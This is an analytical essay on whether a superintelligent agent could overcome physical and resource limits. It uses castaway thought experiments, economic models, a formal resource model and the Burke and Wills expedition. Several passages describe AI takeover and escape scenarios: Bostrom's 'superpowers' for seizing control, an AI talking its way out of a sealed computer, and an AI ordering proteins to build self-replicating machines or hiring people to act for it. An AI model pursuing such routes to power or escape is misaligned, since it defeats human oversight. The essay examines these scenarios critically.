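# Physical and resource constraints on what a superintelligent agent can achieve

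## Intelligence, starting means and power

Physical and resource constraints are the limits that a superintelligent agent's surroundings set on what it can achieve, however intelligent it is. Suppose a mind far better than any human's finds itself in an ordinary human body on an uninhabited island. The island has wood, stone, sand, seawater and perhaps some iron ore, but no metal tools, electricity or other people. Could the agent build a forge, then a generator, then a radio? Could it leave? If it would instead spend its years gathering food and repairing its shelter, much as a sensible sailor would, what would that imply about superintelligence in other settings?

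Writers disagree sharply about such cases. Some make the castaway argument, which is that intelligence alone gives little power because a stranded genius would achieve little. Others expect the genius to escape. They disagree partly about facts, such as how hard it is to make steel by hand. Much of the disagreement is also about words, because "superintelligence", "intelligence" and "power" each have more than one meaning, and an argument can look sound even though a term changes meaning between its premises.

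### What a superintelligence is

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) gives an early definition of superintelligence that is still close to common usage. It defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses even the most gifted people in nearly every field, and it counts creative work in science, wisdom and skill in dealing with people among those fields. Such an intellect could run on a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. The definition excludes companies and the scientific community. They do things that no individual can do, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they perform worse than a single brain (nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community"). Excluding them is useful in the island case because a company also has staff, buildings and a bank account, so it is hard to tell how much of its success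 comes from thinking.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), which uses chaos theory to look for limits on prediction, defines superintelligence more strictly. Its agent has arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or arbitrarily large amounts of compute, memory and bandwidth, and is restrained only by the laws of physics. Any limit on this agent also applies to every lesser mind, but a proof that it could leave the island would not show that a mind merely much cleverer than Einstein could. Memory and computation also need hardware and electricity, so the strict definition, read literally, gives the agent both on the island. For questions about scarcity, it is safer to define a superintelligence as an agent that is bound by physical law but has cognitive ability far exceeding that of the best humans in nearly every field, and to count its hardware among the things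 it may lack.

Neither definition implies omnipotence. Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, says that a superintelligence cannot bring about every describable outcome with the resources and options it has. The entry instead requires it to be efficient relative to humans. If the agent follows a policy π₀, no human should be able to name another policy π₁ that would, as far as anyone can see, give the agent more of what it wants. This rules out arguments that depend on the castaway overlooking something the critic has thought of, but leaves open how good the best available policy is. Arbital adds that "bounded" does not mean "small". A supernova is only finitely hot, but a flame-retardant suit is still no use against it. This is a fair warning against complacency, though it gives no figure for any particular bound.

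### Choosing well and having something to choose from

An agent's intelligence is how well it chooses among the actions open to it. Its starting means are everything else it has at the outset: body, tools, materials, energy, data, money and helpers. Its power is what it can bring about.

An agent's reachable outcomes are the states of the world that at least one sequence of actions open to it would bring about. A genius and a dull castaway with the same body, on the same island and with the same materials, have the same reachable outcomes, because the dull one can make every movement the genius can. If there is ore in the hills, some very long sequence of hand movements digs clay, builds a furnace, makes charcoal and ends with an iron knife, but the dull castaway will almost certainly never find that sequence. An agent's means and location determine which outcomes are reachable, and its intelligence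 determines which of those comes about. An escape can therefore fail because no sequence of actions leads off the island, or because one does and the agent cannot find it, and more intelligence can fix only the second problem.

Philosophers of action have drawn similar distinctions for reasons unrelated to AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racquet or ball. She has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability, because she is in no position to serve now. The entry also reports Kadri Vihvelin's distinction between narrow abilities, which depend only on an agent's internal constitution, and wide abilities, which also depend on its surroundings. Exact duplicates have the same narrow abilities wherever they are, so a superintelligence in a laboratory and its duplicate on the island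 are equally intelligent but differ enormously in power. The entry credits Alfred Mele with distinguishing a thin sense of being able to do something from a sense that requires control. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to do so only in the thin sense, and the same would be true of a dull castaway who made iron by accident.

A popular definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, blurs these distinctions. By that definition, heads of state would be the most intelligent people alive. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says someone raised this point with him, using Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin as examples, and he agrees that the conclusion is wrong. Rulers are competent, but Patel argues that power in the real world comes mostly from having the authority and trust to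 get many people to work together. In the terms above, a ruler has vast starting means, mostly people who will help.

One fix is to define intelligence over many environments at once. The blog post *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* quotes Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments". Doing badly on a bare island is then only weak evidence against an agent's intelligence, since it may do superbly nearly everywhere else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, suggested a different fix on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. He measured an agent's optimization power by how improbable a target it can hit, then divided by the resources it used. Dividing by resources answers a reader's earlier objection to the undivided measure, which was that wealth and power also let people reach unlikely goals.

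Yudkowsky measures intelligence as optimization divided by resources used, so a more intelligent agent can be less powerful. Suppose a castaway building a canoe scores 10 units of optimization from 1 unit of resources, and a shipyard scores 1,000 from 1,000. The castaway is ten times as efficient, but the shipyard's optimization score is 100 times as high.

### Intelligence and techne

Another reader in the same discussion called wealth a way of outsourcing intelligence, because someone who buys a phone pays for the cleverness of the engineers who designed it. Other tools, such as a steel axe, are also the result of a great deal of other people's thinking. An island without metal lacks most of the products of past intelligence.

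Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish "intelligence", an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a Greek word they use for a more general ability to solve problems, for example with technological artifacts. They observe that human intelligence has changed little over historical time, while human techne has improved considerably. Techne also varies more from person to person than intelligence does. From this they infer that if machines overtake human techne, the transition will probably be prolonged rather than explosive, and that human organisations could keep control of AI. Greater variation presumably implies a slower transition because the wider the spread among people, the more a machine has to improve to get from the level of the least capable person to that of the most capable.

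People with brains much like ours lived for many thousands of years without metal, so brains of that quality do not produce metallurgy quickly by themselves. This history is relevant to the island scenario, but we cannot infer from it how quickly a far better brain would develop metallurgy, because no such brain has existed. The term "techne" covers both know-how and equipment, but a stranded engineer keeps her know-how and loses her workshop. It also matters greatly whether a superintelligent castaway arrives knowing all of modern chemistry or has to discover it on the island, so anyone describing the scenario should specify which they mean.

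*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the opposite emphasis. It argues that small advantages in science, technology and strategy have repeatedly let one human group, such as the Spanish conquistadors, dominate another, though the groups did not differ significantly in brain size or architecture. This can be used both for and against the argument that intelligence becomes power. If a modest lead decided such contests, a large one might decide them overwhelmingly. But the conquistadors' lead was in technical know-how that they brought with them by ship.

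Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* attributes humanity's dominance to a slight expansion of its cognitive functions compared with other animals. In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis replied that the much larger growth in brain size and complexity before humans appeared had brought no such gain in power. Perhaps, he wrote, a supercomputer will be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. Davis is right that power does not rise in proportion to brain size. But elephants never developed technology such as smelting, and Bostrom's claim is about what became possible once a particular threshold had been crossed.

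### When more intelligence stops helping

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in an October 2024 essay that people borrow an idea from economics and think about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence adds when everything else stays the same. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes his example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots and gains little from hiring more pilots once it has run out of planes.

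Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, turn the idea into a model of a whole economy. Physical capabilities let people affect the world, and intelligence lets them do it well. Output *Y* depends on physical production *P* and intelligence production *I* through a function with a constant elasticity of substitution, a number that measures how readily one input can stand in for the other. A standard way to write it is

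*Y* = [*aP*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*I*^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where *a* is the weight on the physical input and the elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, and each is of limited use without the other. With *a* = ½ and ρ = −1, chosen here for easy arithmetic, the formula becomes *Y* = 2*PI*/(*P* + *I*). Hold *P* at 1. Output is 1 when *I* is 1, about 1.82 when *I* is 10, and about 1.998 when *I* is 1,000. It never reaches 2. If the inputs are good substitutes, with ρ above zero, output grows without limit as intelligence grows, even though *P* stays put.

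In support of complementarity, Kording and Marinescu cite findings that people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful and that extra researchers add less and less to science. All of this evidence comes from within the human range of intelligence. The assumption that *P* stays at 1 is a more serious problem for the castaway case, because a castaway can use intelligence to raise *P* by making a stone axe, then a kiln, then a bellows. The model shows why a genius with fixed means can achieve only so much, but whether the castaway's means must stay fixed depends on what the island provides.

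### What a place can lack

An environment is resource-poor if an agent can access only a small part of the matter, energy, tools, data and helpers that its goal requires. An island with fish and fresh water may have plenty for someone who wants to live to seventy, but it is resource-poor for someone who wants to make a microchip.

The physicist David Deutsch argues that the open-ended growth of knowledge requires matter, energy and evidence, and that even the emptiest places have some of each. In a TEDGlobal talk, Deutsch (2005) estimates that a cube of intergalactic space the size of the solar system contains a million tons of matter. Nearly all of it is hydrogen, but fusion could turn it into other elements and supply power, and a telescope there would show galaxies in every direction. He concludes that the limiting factor, there and on Earth, is "not resources but knowledge".

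Deutsch's list leaves out tools, and his example shows why they matter. The first fusion device needs parts made of heavier elements, which a cube of hydrogen does not supply, so somebody has to bring the device and the equipment that collects the gas. The list should also include helpers and time. Helpers matter because furnaces, farms and mines all need tending, and one body can tend only one at a time. Time matters because faster thinking does not speed up physical processes. *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that a digital mind on existing hardware could run 10,000 times as fast as a human one, assuming a thousand transistor switches for each neuron firing. Such a mind could do more than a year of thinking during each hour that a kiln burned.

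*Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive simulator based on Amodei's essay, lists slow real-world experiments, missing data, intrinsic complexity, human resistance and physical law as limits on what intelligence can achieve.

Thought experiments about stranded geniuses often remove several resources at once without saying so. The island at the head of this section removes metal tools, concentrated energy, written records, every other specialist and, because the agent has a human body, all but a few decades of time. If the agent fails, we cannot tell which loss was responsible. It is better to restore one resource at a time, for example by giving the castaway only two hundred willing workers or only a crate of steel tools, and compare how much each changes the prediction. Someone who expects the workers to change everything is claiming that labour is the bottleneck, which is not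 much of a claim about intelligence.

### Barren places and guarded places

A prisoner in a city jail also has almost nothing, but for a different reason than the castaway. The jail is a guarded place, where food, tools, telephones and cars are all within a mile but people withhold them. The castaway is in a barren place, where the resources do not exist in usable form, so no one could supply them by changing their mind.

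An empty island and a guarded place call for different skills. *Superintelligence 8* summarises six "superpowers" that Bostrom thinks would matter to an AI seeking control of the world: amplifying its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. On an empty island there is nobody to manipulate, no computer to hack and no customer to earn money from. Strategy is reduced to planning because there is no opponent. In a guarded place those skills matter, and persuading one guard may be more useful than a lifetime's work in metallurgy. Evidence from one setting therefore transfers poorly to the other. For example, an AI's success in talking its way out of a sealed computer doesn't show whether it could make a computer from sand.

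Physical constraints concern barren places, where the needed resources are absent. Guarded places, where the resources exist but others control them, are relevant only when a scenario combines both conditions, such as a lunar colony that depends on shipments from Earth.

### Impossible and merely slow

"It could not get off the island" may mean that no sequence of actions leads off, or that every such sequence takes too long. Deutsch is concerned with the first meaning. He asks what could prevent a transformation that physics allows, other than not knowing how to do it. Lack of time could also prevent it, since a castaway with a failing heart may know how to escape but die before he can finish.

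Bostrom's "wise-singleton sustainability threshold" deliberately ignores time pressure. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 8*, a set of capabilities passes the threshold if an agent with those capabilities could take over much of the accessible universe, given that it was patient, careful about threats to its existence, well coordinated internally and free of opponents. Bostrom thinks the threshold is low and that human intelligence already passes it. If he is right, superhuman intelligence is not strictly necessary for enormous achievements and mainly brings them sooner. But his claim assumes an agent that survives long enough to be patient, and an agent on an island would also have to work out how to survive.

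Slow growth can make a task impossible for an agent with a limited lifespan. Suppose the castaway begins with one kilogram of usable tools and needs a thousand tonnes of equipment, a millionfold increase. That takes about 20 doublings. If the stock doubles every year, the castaway can finish in 20 years. If it doubles every five years, the work takes a century. An agent that did not age could still finish, but the castaway would die after a little over half the doublings, with only a tiny fraction of the thousand tonnes.

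A self-expanding production system starts from a seed, the equipment present at the beginning. It grows by bootstrapping, using simple means to make better ones, and those to make better ones still. Doubling time is the time a growing stock of machines, energy or output takes to double. Steady doubling can continue only if nothing essential runs out, so it depends on closure, the fraction of its own parts, materials and energy that the system can supply for itself. For example, a workshop that can make everything except its own bearings stops when the bearings wear out.

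Three more terms apply to particular versions of the problem. An AI system is self-sufficient if it could maintain and replace its hardware and power supply without human labour. Such a system needs chips and generators as the castaway needs food and water. Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way of making things with nanoscale machines that place molecules precisely and can copy themselves. If it worked, the seed might be very small. Delta-v is the total change of speed a rocket must produce to make a given journey. An agent stranded on the Moon needs a rocket that can produce enough delta-v to leave, whereas a castaway needs only a seaworthy raft.

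## The castaway argument and its relatives

In October 2016 the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave a short version of the castaway argument at a conference in Zagreb. His talk, published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), argues against the fear that a machine smarter than its makers would take over the world. Cegłowski grants that such a machine is possible and that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. For all anyone knows, he says, the smartest possible mind could be twice as smart as a person or sixty thousand times as smart. But he doubts that this intelligence would let the machine do very much.

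### Chip designers on an island

One of Cegłowski's objections takes its name from *Gilligan's Island*, a 1960s American television comedy about castaways. One of them, the Professor, is a brilliant scientist who at one point makes a radio out of coconuts, yet the group cannot build a boat. Cegłowski adds that Intel's best chip designers, marooned in the same way, would need "centuries" to get back to making microchips. He thinks people who fear AI treat intelligence as a property of individual minds, when much of it belongs to a whole civilisation and its culture.

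The designers keep everything they know but lose their factories, suppliers, electricity, and colleagues in thousands of other trades. The example is weak evidence about superintelligence because the designers are ordinary clever humans, and Cegłowski offers no calculation to support his estimate of "centuries".

"Centuries" also implies that the job is possible, though slow. People took roughly seven thousand years to get from smelting copper to making microchips. If the designers and their descendants needed five hundred, they would be fourteen times as fast, and their main advantage over their ancestors would be what they knew. So if Cegłowski's guess is right, knowledge is worth a great deal even on a bare island. A better mind might go faster still. How much faster depends on how much of the five hundred years would go into puzzling and failed attempts, and how much into digging, hauling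 and raising children to help, which Cegłowski does not estimate.

In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, answered Cegłowski point by point in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. On the Gilligan's Island objection, MIRI argues that Cegłowski has things backwards, because digital minds could pool their intelligence better than people can. A server farm might run one Einstein on each blade (a thin computer that slots into a rack), so a single rack would hold several villages of them. When one learned something, the rest could have that knowledge almost at once. Adding another Einstein would only require copying code, and they would all start with humanity's accumulated knowledge.

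MIRI's reply is a good answer to the complaint about lone minds, but it does little about missing equipment. Cegłowski's designers were already a team and already knew how chips work. A thousand Einsteins in their place would still have no furnace, and the rack running them would need electricity. But MIRI was writing about Einsteins in a server farm, not on an island, so its reply is about where AI systems are likely to be.

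### Cats and emus

Cegłowski also gives examples about bodies. In the first, Stephen Hawking, who was alive at the time of the talk and almost completely paralysed, wants his cat to get into its carrier. However well he models the cat's behaviour, he can't make it go in if it doesn't want to. Cegłowski considers the comparison fair because an AI would also start without a body, on a server somewhere, and would have to talk to people to get what it wanted. In the second example, Einstein, who was apparently a burly man, has the same task. He could use force, but force has nothing to do with intelligence, and the cat might resist successfully. In the last example, Australian soldiers in the 1930s went after emus with machine guns on trucks, but the emus scattered into the landscape and the soldiers failed.

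Unlike the castaway, Hawking has everything the job requires in the house except working hands, and in real life he would have asked somebody to do it. MIRI makes much the same point about AI. With an internet connection, an AI could trade stocks, send email, employ freelancers and rent computers, and it could hire someone through TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs service, to put a cat in a carrier. MIRI suggests that Einstein train the cat with rewards over time. It adds that people are much easier than cats to influence with words alone, because they cooperate and act on abstract reasons.

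MIRI replies to the emu example that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. That is true, but people also had centuries to develop the chemistry and factories needed to make the poison. The rat example therefore shows what intelligence can do when it can keep expanding its tools and resources, which the castaway may be unable to do.

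### Strong AI for the Sumerians

In a very short 2024 Marginal Revolution post, *Strong AI and the O-Ring model*, the economist Tyler Cowen imagines giving strong AI to people in earlier periods. He starts with the Sumerians and asks whether they could put it to much use. Electricity would be an immediate problem, though not the only one. He then imagines giving the AI to a caveman, to Thomas Edison (who did have electricity), to the early twentieth-century British prime minister Lord Asquith, and to Adlai Stevenson, who ran for US president in the 1950s. He ends by asking where we are in this sequence, but does not answer.

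The post's title refers to a model by the economist Michael Kremer, who named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Production consists of *n* tasks, a worker does task *i* with a quality *q*ᵢ between 0 and 1, and output is proportional to the product

*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ.

Suppose output is the product of the quality of five tasks, and a society does each at 0.5, for an output of about 0.03. An AI that does one of the tasks perfectly doubles this to about 0.06 and can add nothing more. In a society that does the other four at 0.9, the same improvement raises output from about 0.33 to 0.66, a gain about ten times as large. If any quality is zero, output is zero no matter how well the society does the other tasks, which is roughly the situation of an AI in Sumer with no electricity to run on.

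However, the formula assumes the quality of the other four tasks stays fixed while the AI improves one. A Sumerian AI with its own power supply could advise people who already had kilns, irrigation and thousands of labourers, and the quality of the other tasks would presumably start to rise. The caveman could follow far less of the advice. Cowen's sequence is useful because it shifts the question from whether intelligence is useful without means to how its value changes as means increase.

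Wait But Why's *How Useful Would Your Current Knowledge Be* poses a related puzzle. You walk through a time warp, arrive naked in 10,000 BC, and join a friendly tribe of hunter-gatherers. How could you use twelve thousand years of later discoveries to improve their lives? The post leaves the answer to its readers. The traveller has helpers and some knowledge from the future, but no tools and only ordinary intelligence. You may know that penicillin comes from a mould, for example, but not how to purify it. So a disappointing answer may show only how little one person remembers, which would not be a problem for a superintelligence that had read the entire chemistry literature.

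The essay *cultural accumulation* avoids this difficulty by sending experts back in time. It argues that a microwave-oven engineer probably couldn't introduce microwave ovens in the year 1200, and that a chip engineer probably wouldn't get far with chips, because both depend on technologies that depend on others "too many layers back". It then considers whether the whole society of 2020, including the people who know how to extrude metal and build factories, could return straight to its old level of technology. If the full society would recover within a few decades but the lone engineer never would, that suggests the engineer mostly lacks colleagues. A recovery that took even the full society centuries would suggest that the main problem is missing tools.

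### The environment as the bottleneck

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argues in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" that intelligence is one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. "A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape," he writes. He adds that a gifted person ten thousand years ago would have spoken a language of fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read, and met few mental challenges. Yudkowsky quotes the essay passage by passage in his reply, MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

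He also thinks that a superhuman brain in a human body, placed in the modern world instead of on the island, would probably achieve no more than a smart contemporary person does. If it could do more, he argues, people with exceptionally high IQs would already be solving the great outstanding problems, and they aren't.

Chollet conflates the effect of surroundings on how intelligent a mind becomes with their effect on what a mind of given intelligence can do. The child in the jungle illustrates only the first effect, whereas the castaway, who arrives fully educated and lacks only resources, illustrates the second. Yudkowsky replies that human children reliably grow up around other humans, so there was no selection pressure for brains that could develop without them. An engineered mind would not necessarily need other humans to develop.

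On high IQs, Yudkowsky replies that humans differ very little from one another. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than normal, or 10,000 times faster. The smartest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket would not show that no human would walk on the Moon. Yudkowsky also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that became far better than any human at the board game Go after playing against itself for three days. No person could have reinvented the game's strategy alone and then beaten the masters.

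He is right that the best human performance isn't the limit of what a mind can do. But both of his examples depended on resources that others supplied. AlphaGo Zero was given the complete rules of Go and could play as many games as its computers had time for, so it didn't have to find raw materials. The people who walked on the Moon wore suits that other people had made on Earth, and without those suits they would have died there, as an octopus would.

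In the reply most relevant to the island, Yudkowsky suggests that Chollet may mean opportunities come one after another, so that today's technology makes possible only the next advance. If so, he asks, why couldn't a more powerful intelligence go through the sequence much faster? He warns against inferring from "some amount of experience is necessary" that "so much is necessary that it slows everything down".

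He doesn't claim that progress speeds up as much as thinking does, either. He guesses that if AI researchers' brains ran 1,000 times as fast, and the researchers had computers but could do no new physics or biology experiments, AI progress might speed up by a factor of 50. That guess is about software, where a failed experiment uses some computer time. In metallurgy, a failed experiment uses up a furnace-load of charcoal, and somebody has to cut more wood for the next one, so we'd expect a smaller factor there.

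The computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees with part of Chollet's essay. He writes that some individuals have profoundly influenced history, but typically not through intelligence alone, and he mentions the sad story of the child prodigy William James Sidis. He disagrees with Chollet about the pace of science. He argues that a simulated population of even average humans, with more people running faster, would speed up discovery, and that science already accelerates because scientists use its products to do more science. The mechanism he describes requires both ideas and instruments to accumulate.

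Yudkowsky puts less weight on the number of people. He points to an online chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players led by four chess masters, and takes it as a sign that human brains combine inefficiently. That is true of choosing a chess move, but twenty people can dig together rather efficiently, and castaways on an island have a lot of digging to do.

### Thinkism

The technology writer Kevin Kelly makes a related objection in *Thinkism*, published on The Technium. He criticizes a story in which a smarter-than-human AI appears on the internet, works out how to design proteins within hours, and emails orders to laboratories. Two days later, it receives proteins by courier that assemble themselves into a tiny machine, which can build better machines. Kelly says the story confuses intelligence with work, a mistake he calls "thinkism", the belief that one can solve problems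 just by thinking hard enough about them.

Finding out how cells age requires experiments on living cells, which take days, months or years. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) claims that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider. This is too strong, since they might well find something in the data that existing colliders have already produced. Kelly adds that a simulated cell runs faster than a real one only because the programmer has left something out, and that somebody must still check the result against a real cell, at the real cell's pace.

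Unlike the castaway, Kelly's AI has access to the world's laboratories, couriers and scientific literature, and lacks only experimental results and the time to get them. This makes his argument harder to dismiss on the grounds that an AI would have internet access. It also leads him to a milder conclusion, that a very intelligent AI would speed up science but would not get results in a day or a year.

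Persuasion's *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* applies the same idea to the economy. It argues that a smart machine may plan a better mousetrap, but no machine controls the capabilities needed to make it. The essay also holds that growth depends on building real objects and that the planet's materials are finite. These constraints would be a serious obstacle to building a million new factories within days, but not to making a mousetrap, since existing factories accept orders.

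### The argument in numbered steps

With the television comedy and the cats removed, the castaway argument has five steps:

1. What an agent achieves depends on its starting means as well as on its intelligence.
2. In some places, no sequence of available actions leads to greater means or to an exit.
3. So in those places even unlimited intelligence achieves little.
4. The situation of a real AI is relevantly similar to being in such a place.
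5. So the power of a real AI has the same kind of limit.

"Unlimited" here means arbitrarily clever but still bound by physical law, and without free computers.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. By step 2, no sequence of actions lets the agent leave or increase its means. By step 1, what it achieves depends on those means, and intelligence can at most put them to their best use, so an agent with small means can achieve little. Step 2 has to cover sequences of actions, not only single actions, because stacking stones does not by itself increase anyone's means, but stacking them into a kiln and then firing it might. "Achieves" also has to refer to large physical changes, because a stranded mathematician could prove a great theorem with a stick and wet sand.

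Step 3 covers only places where nothing leads to greater means, so step 5 does not follow from it alone. Applying the argument to a real AI also requires step 4, the claim that the AI's situation is similar to the castaway's, and most of the dispute is about that claim. Cegłowski supports it by saying that an AI would sit on a server and could only talk. Chollet in effect extends the claim to the whole modern world. MIRI's remarks about freelancers and stock trades all respond to step 4 and don't challenge the first three steps. You can therefore agree with Cegłowski about the island and with MIRI about the server farm. Which of them is right about the server farm depends on what an AI would find around it on today's Earth.

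### A formal version

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model to show that agents with very different goals would tend to gather resources. The model also fits the castaway well. Its universe consists of regions, each in some state. At each time step the agent holds a set of resources *R*ₜ, divides some or all of them among the regions, and takes one action in each region. The resources it has put into a region determine which actions are possible there. The rules of the universe then give each region's new state and the agent's new resources, *R*ₜ₊₁.

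A strategy is a complete list of actions and allocations from beginning to end. It is feasible if the agent has the resources for every action at the moment it takes it. The agent has a utility function *U*, which scores final states by how much it likes them, and it picks the feasible strategy with the highest score:

agent's choice = argmax *U*(strategy), over all feasible strategies.

The starting state, the starting resources *R*₀ and the rules of the universe determine which strategies are feasible. So, as with the genius and the dull castaway, an agent can use its intelligence to choose among reachable outcomes but not to add to them.

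The model can also represent step 2, that the agent has no way to gain greater means. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call an action "null" if it produces no resources beyond those the agent put into it. If every action is null in every situation the agent can get into, then *R*₁ contains nothing that was not in *R*₀, *R*₂ contains nothing that was not in *R*₁, and so on. The agent never gains a resource, so it never gains an action that its starting resources did not permit. Benson-Tilsen and Soares model travel in the same way. The agent's actions have no effect in a distant region until it has obtained and spent the resources for the journey, so an agent that can never obtain them never leaves.

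Their toy "Bit Universe" shows how firm such a limit can be. A region is a row of bits, each 0, 1 or X, where X means disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can spend one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1. An agent that likes 1s and starts with ten 0s and no energy must burn one bit for every bit it flips, so it can end with at most five 1s, however intelligent it is. A foolish agent might burn all ten bits and end with none.

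An island with stone and trees is different, because early choices there can make new ones possible later. Suppose a castaway does one thing each season. At first she can fish, twist rope or make a stone adze. Once she has an adze, she can also hollow out a log to make a hull. Once she has both a hull and a rope, she can rig the boat and leave. Over four seasons she has 139 possible plans, counting every order and repetition. Only three of them get her off the island: adze, hull, rope, leave; adze, rope, hull, leave; and rope, adze, hull, leave. She would leave one time in 72 if she picked at random each season from whatever she could then do, and every time if she saw how the steps fitted together.

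Her options grew from three in the first season to five in the last, but all 139 plans were available from the beginning. The claim that "intelligence does not enlarge the set of options" is true of complete plans but false of what the agent can do next, and reading it in the second sense makes the castaway argument sound more convincing than it should. If the island had no stone, she could never make an adze. She would have 16 four-season plans, each consisting only of fishing and rope-making, and none would get her off the island, however intelligent she was.

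Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it requires some resources at the outset, uses none of them up permanently, and yields new ones. Their example is making solar panels, which takes a good deal of energy and later returns it. A castaway with enough resources to carry out even one useful cheap lunch is not stuck in the sense of step 2, provided nothing else needs those resources. She may still be stuck if every cheap lunch on the island requires more than she has, as a steel generator does for someone with no steel.

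Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out two limits of their model. First, its agent always finds the best strategy, which is close to assuming that it knows everything. The model can therefore be used to prove that nobody could leave a place, but not that a real mind would find the way out. Second, the agent stands outside its environment and has no body to feed, unless the modeller adds a rule under which its actions stop having any effect. That rule would be a large part of the problem for a castaway, who may spend most of the day looking for food.

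### Knowing that there is no way out

It is unclear how anyone could establish step 2 for a real place. The writer Scott Alexander, in the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025), describes how enthusiasts reply when more sober people call some feat of superintelligence physically impossible. A chimpanzee in a tree might feel safe from humans because it could never predict arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters, and perhaps we are also wrong about what is impossible. In a similar example from Yudkowsky, someone in 1517 who saw the design of a modern air conditioner could not tell that it would cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the pressure of a gas relates to its temperature.

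These examples are good evidence against arguing for step 2 by thinking of every method you can and finding that none works. They are weaker evidence against arguments that count a limited resource. The limit of five 1s in the Bit Universe holds even for strategies nobody has imagined, because every strategy must use bits for energy. Conservation of energy and of chemical elements can set similar limits in the real world, and the chimpanzee knew of no such laws. The humans under the tree also brought their helicopter from elsewhere, and a human with no equipment could still throw things but would have a harder time.

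Counting arguments of this kind are weak for an ordinary island. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite an estimate that each square metre of land receives on the order of ten million joules of sunlight a day, which is about as much energy as a person eats. The plants on an average square metre hold some ten times that. A wooded island of one square kilometre therefore receives enough energy for a million people, and it also has sand, seawater and perhaps ore. The castaway has hardly any means of collecting that energy, but a good plan might supply the tools. So step 2 is fairly safe for an agent adrift in a nearly empty vacuum with no means of gathering gas, but quite doubtful for a castaway on an island.

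A defender of the argument can retreat to a weaker version of step 2, that no sequence of actions leads out *in the time available*. This is closer to what Cegłowski's "centuries" supports, and it can be true even where escape is possible. In the boat example, no three-season plan gets the castaway to sea, however clever she is, because four things have to happen one after another. The conclusion then weakens to the claim that unlimited intelligence would achieve little by some date, which depends on the shortest chain of steps and how long each step must take.

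Almost nobody in this exchange tries to work out such a chain. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, makes the same complaint about AI forecasts in general in *the missing half of ai futurism debates*. It says people have thought hard about how good AIs might become, but rarely about how hard it is to build particular things, even though a nuclear weapon is harder to develop than an axe. It proposes that researchers pick one technology, define it concretely, and state their assumptions about the AI before estimating how hard the technology would be to build. For Intel's designers, that would mean specifying the chip, the island and the number of people, then going through the furnaces, pumps, lenses and acids that have to be made first.

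## Evidence from stranded people and from AI agents in simulated worlds

Cegłowski's example of chip designers on an island is hypothetical, but capable people have been stranded far from the tools and knowledge they relied on. Joseph Henrich, an evolutionary anthropologist, discusses several such cases in his book *The Secret of Our Success*. OpenEvo's summary of them, *Lost explorers*, describes nineteenth-century European and American explorers who died of disease, or from lack of food, water or shelter, in places where hunter-gatherers had lived for thousands of years. The explorers had the same kind of brains as the local people and often had better equipment, but they didn't know how to live there.

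### Explorers who died where others lived

Robert Burke and William Wills left Melbourne in August 1860 to cross Australia from south to north. They and two other men went on from a depot at Cooper Creek to the north coast, and one of the four died on the way back. The other three reached the depot on 21 April 1861, hours after the men waiting there had given up and left. They were stranded beside a creek where the Yandruwandha people found enough to eat.

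One of the foods was nardoo, a clover-like plant containing an enzyme that breaks down thiamine (vitamin B1). According to the National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills*, the explorers contracted beri-beri, a disease of thiamine deficiency, from eating it. The Yandruwandha ate nardoo regularly and prepared it carefully to remove the enzyme. They gave some of the prepared nardoo to the explorers, but Burke and Wills ate the plant raw. Both were dead by about the end of June. The third man, John King, went to live with the Yandruwandha, and a relief party found him alive on 15 September.

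Nobody in 1861 could have explained what was wrong with raw nardoo, since chemists did not isolate thiamine until 1926. But an explorer could have avoided the disease by copying the Yandruwandha's procedure exactly, including any steps that seemed pointless. A superintelligence that had read modern biochemistry would probably have known not to eat the plant raw. One that hadn't would have needed to notice that the Yandruwandha ate nardoo and stayed healthy. We can't tell from King's survival whether the local people's knowledge or their help mattered more, because he gained both at the same time.

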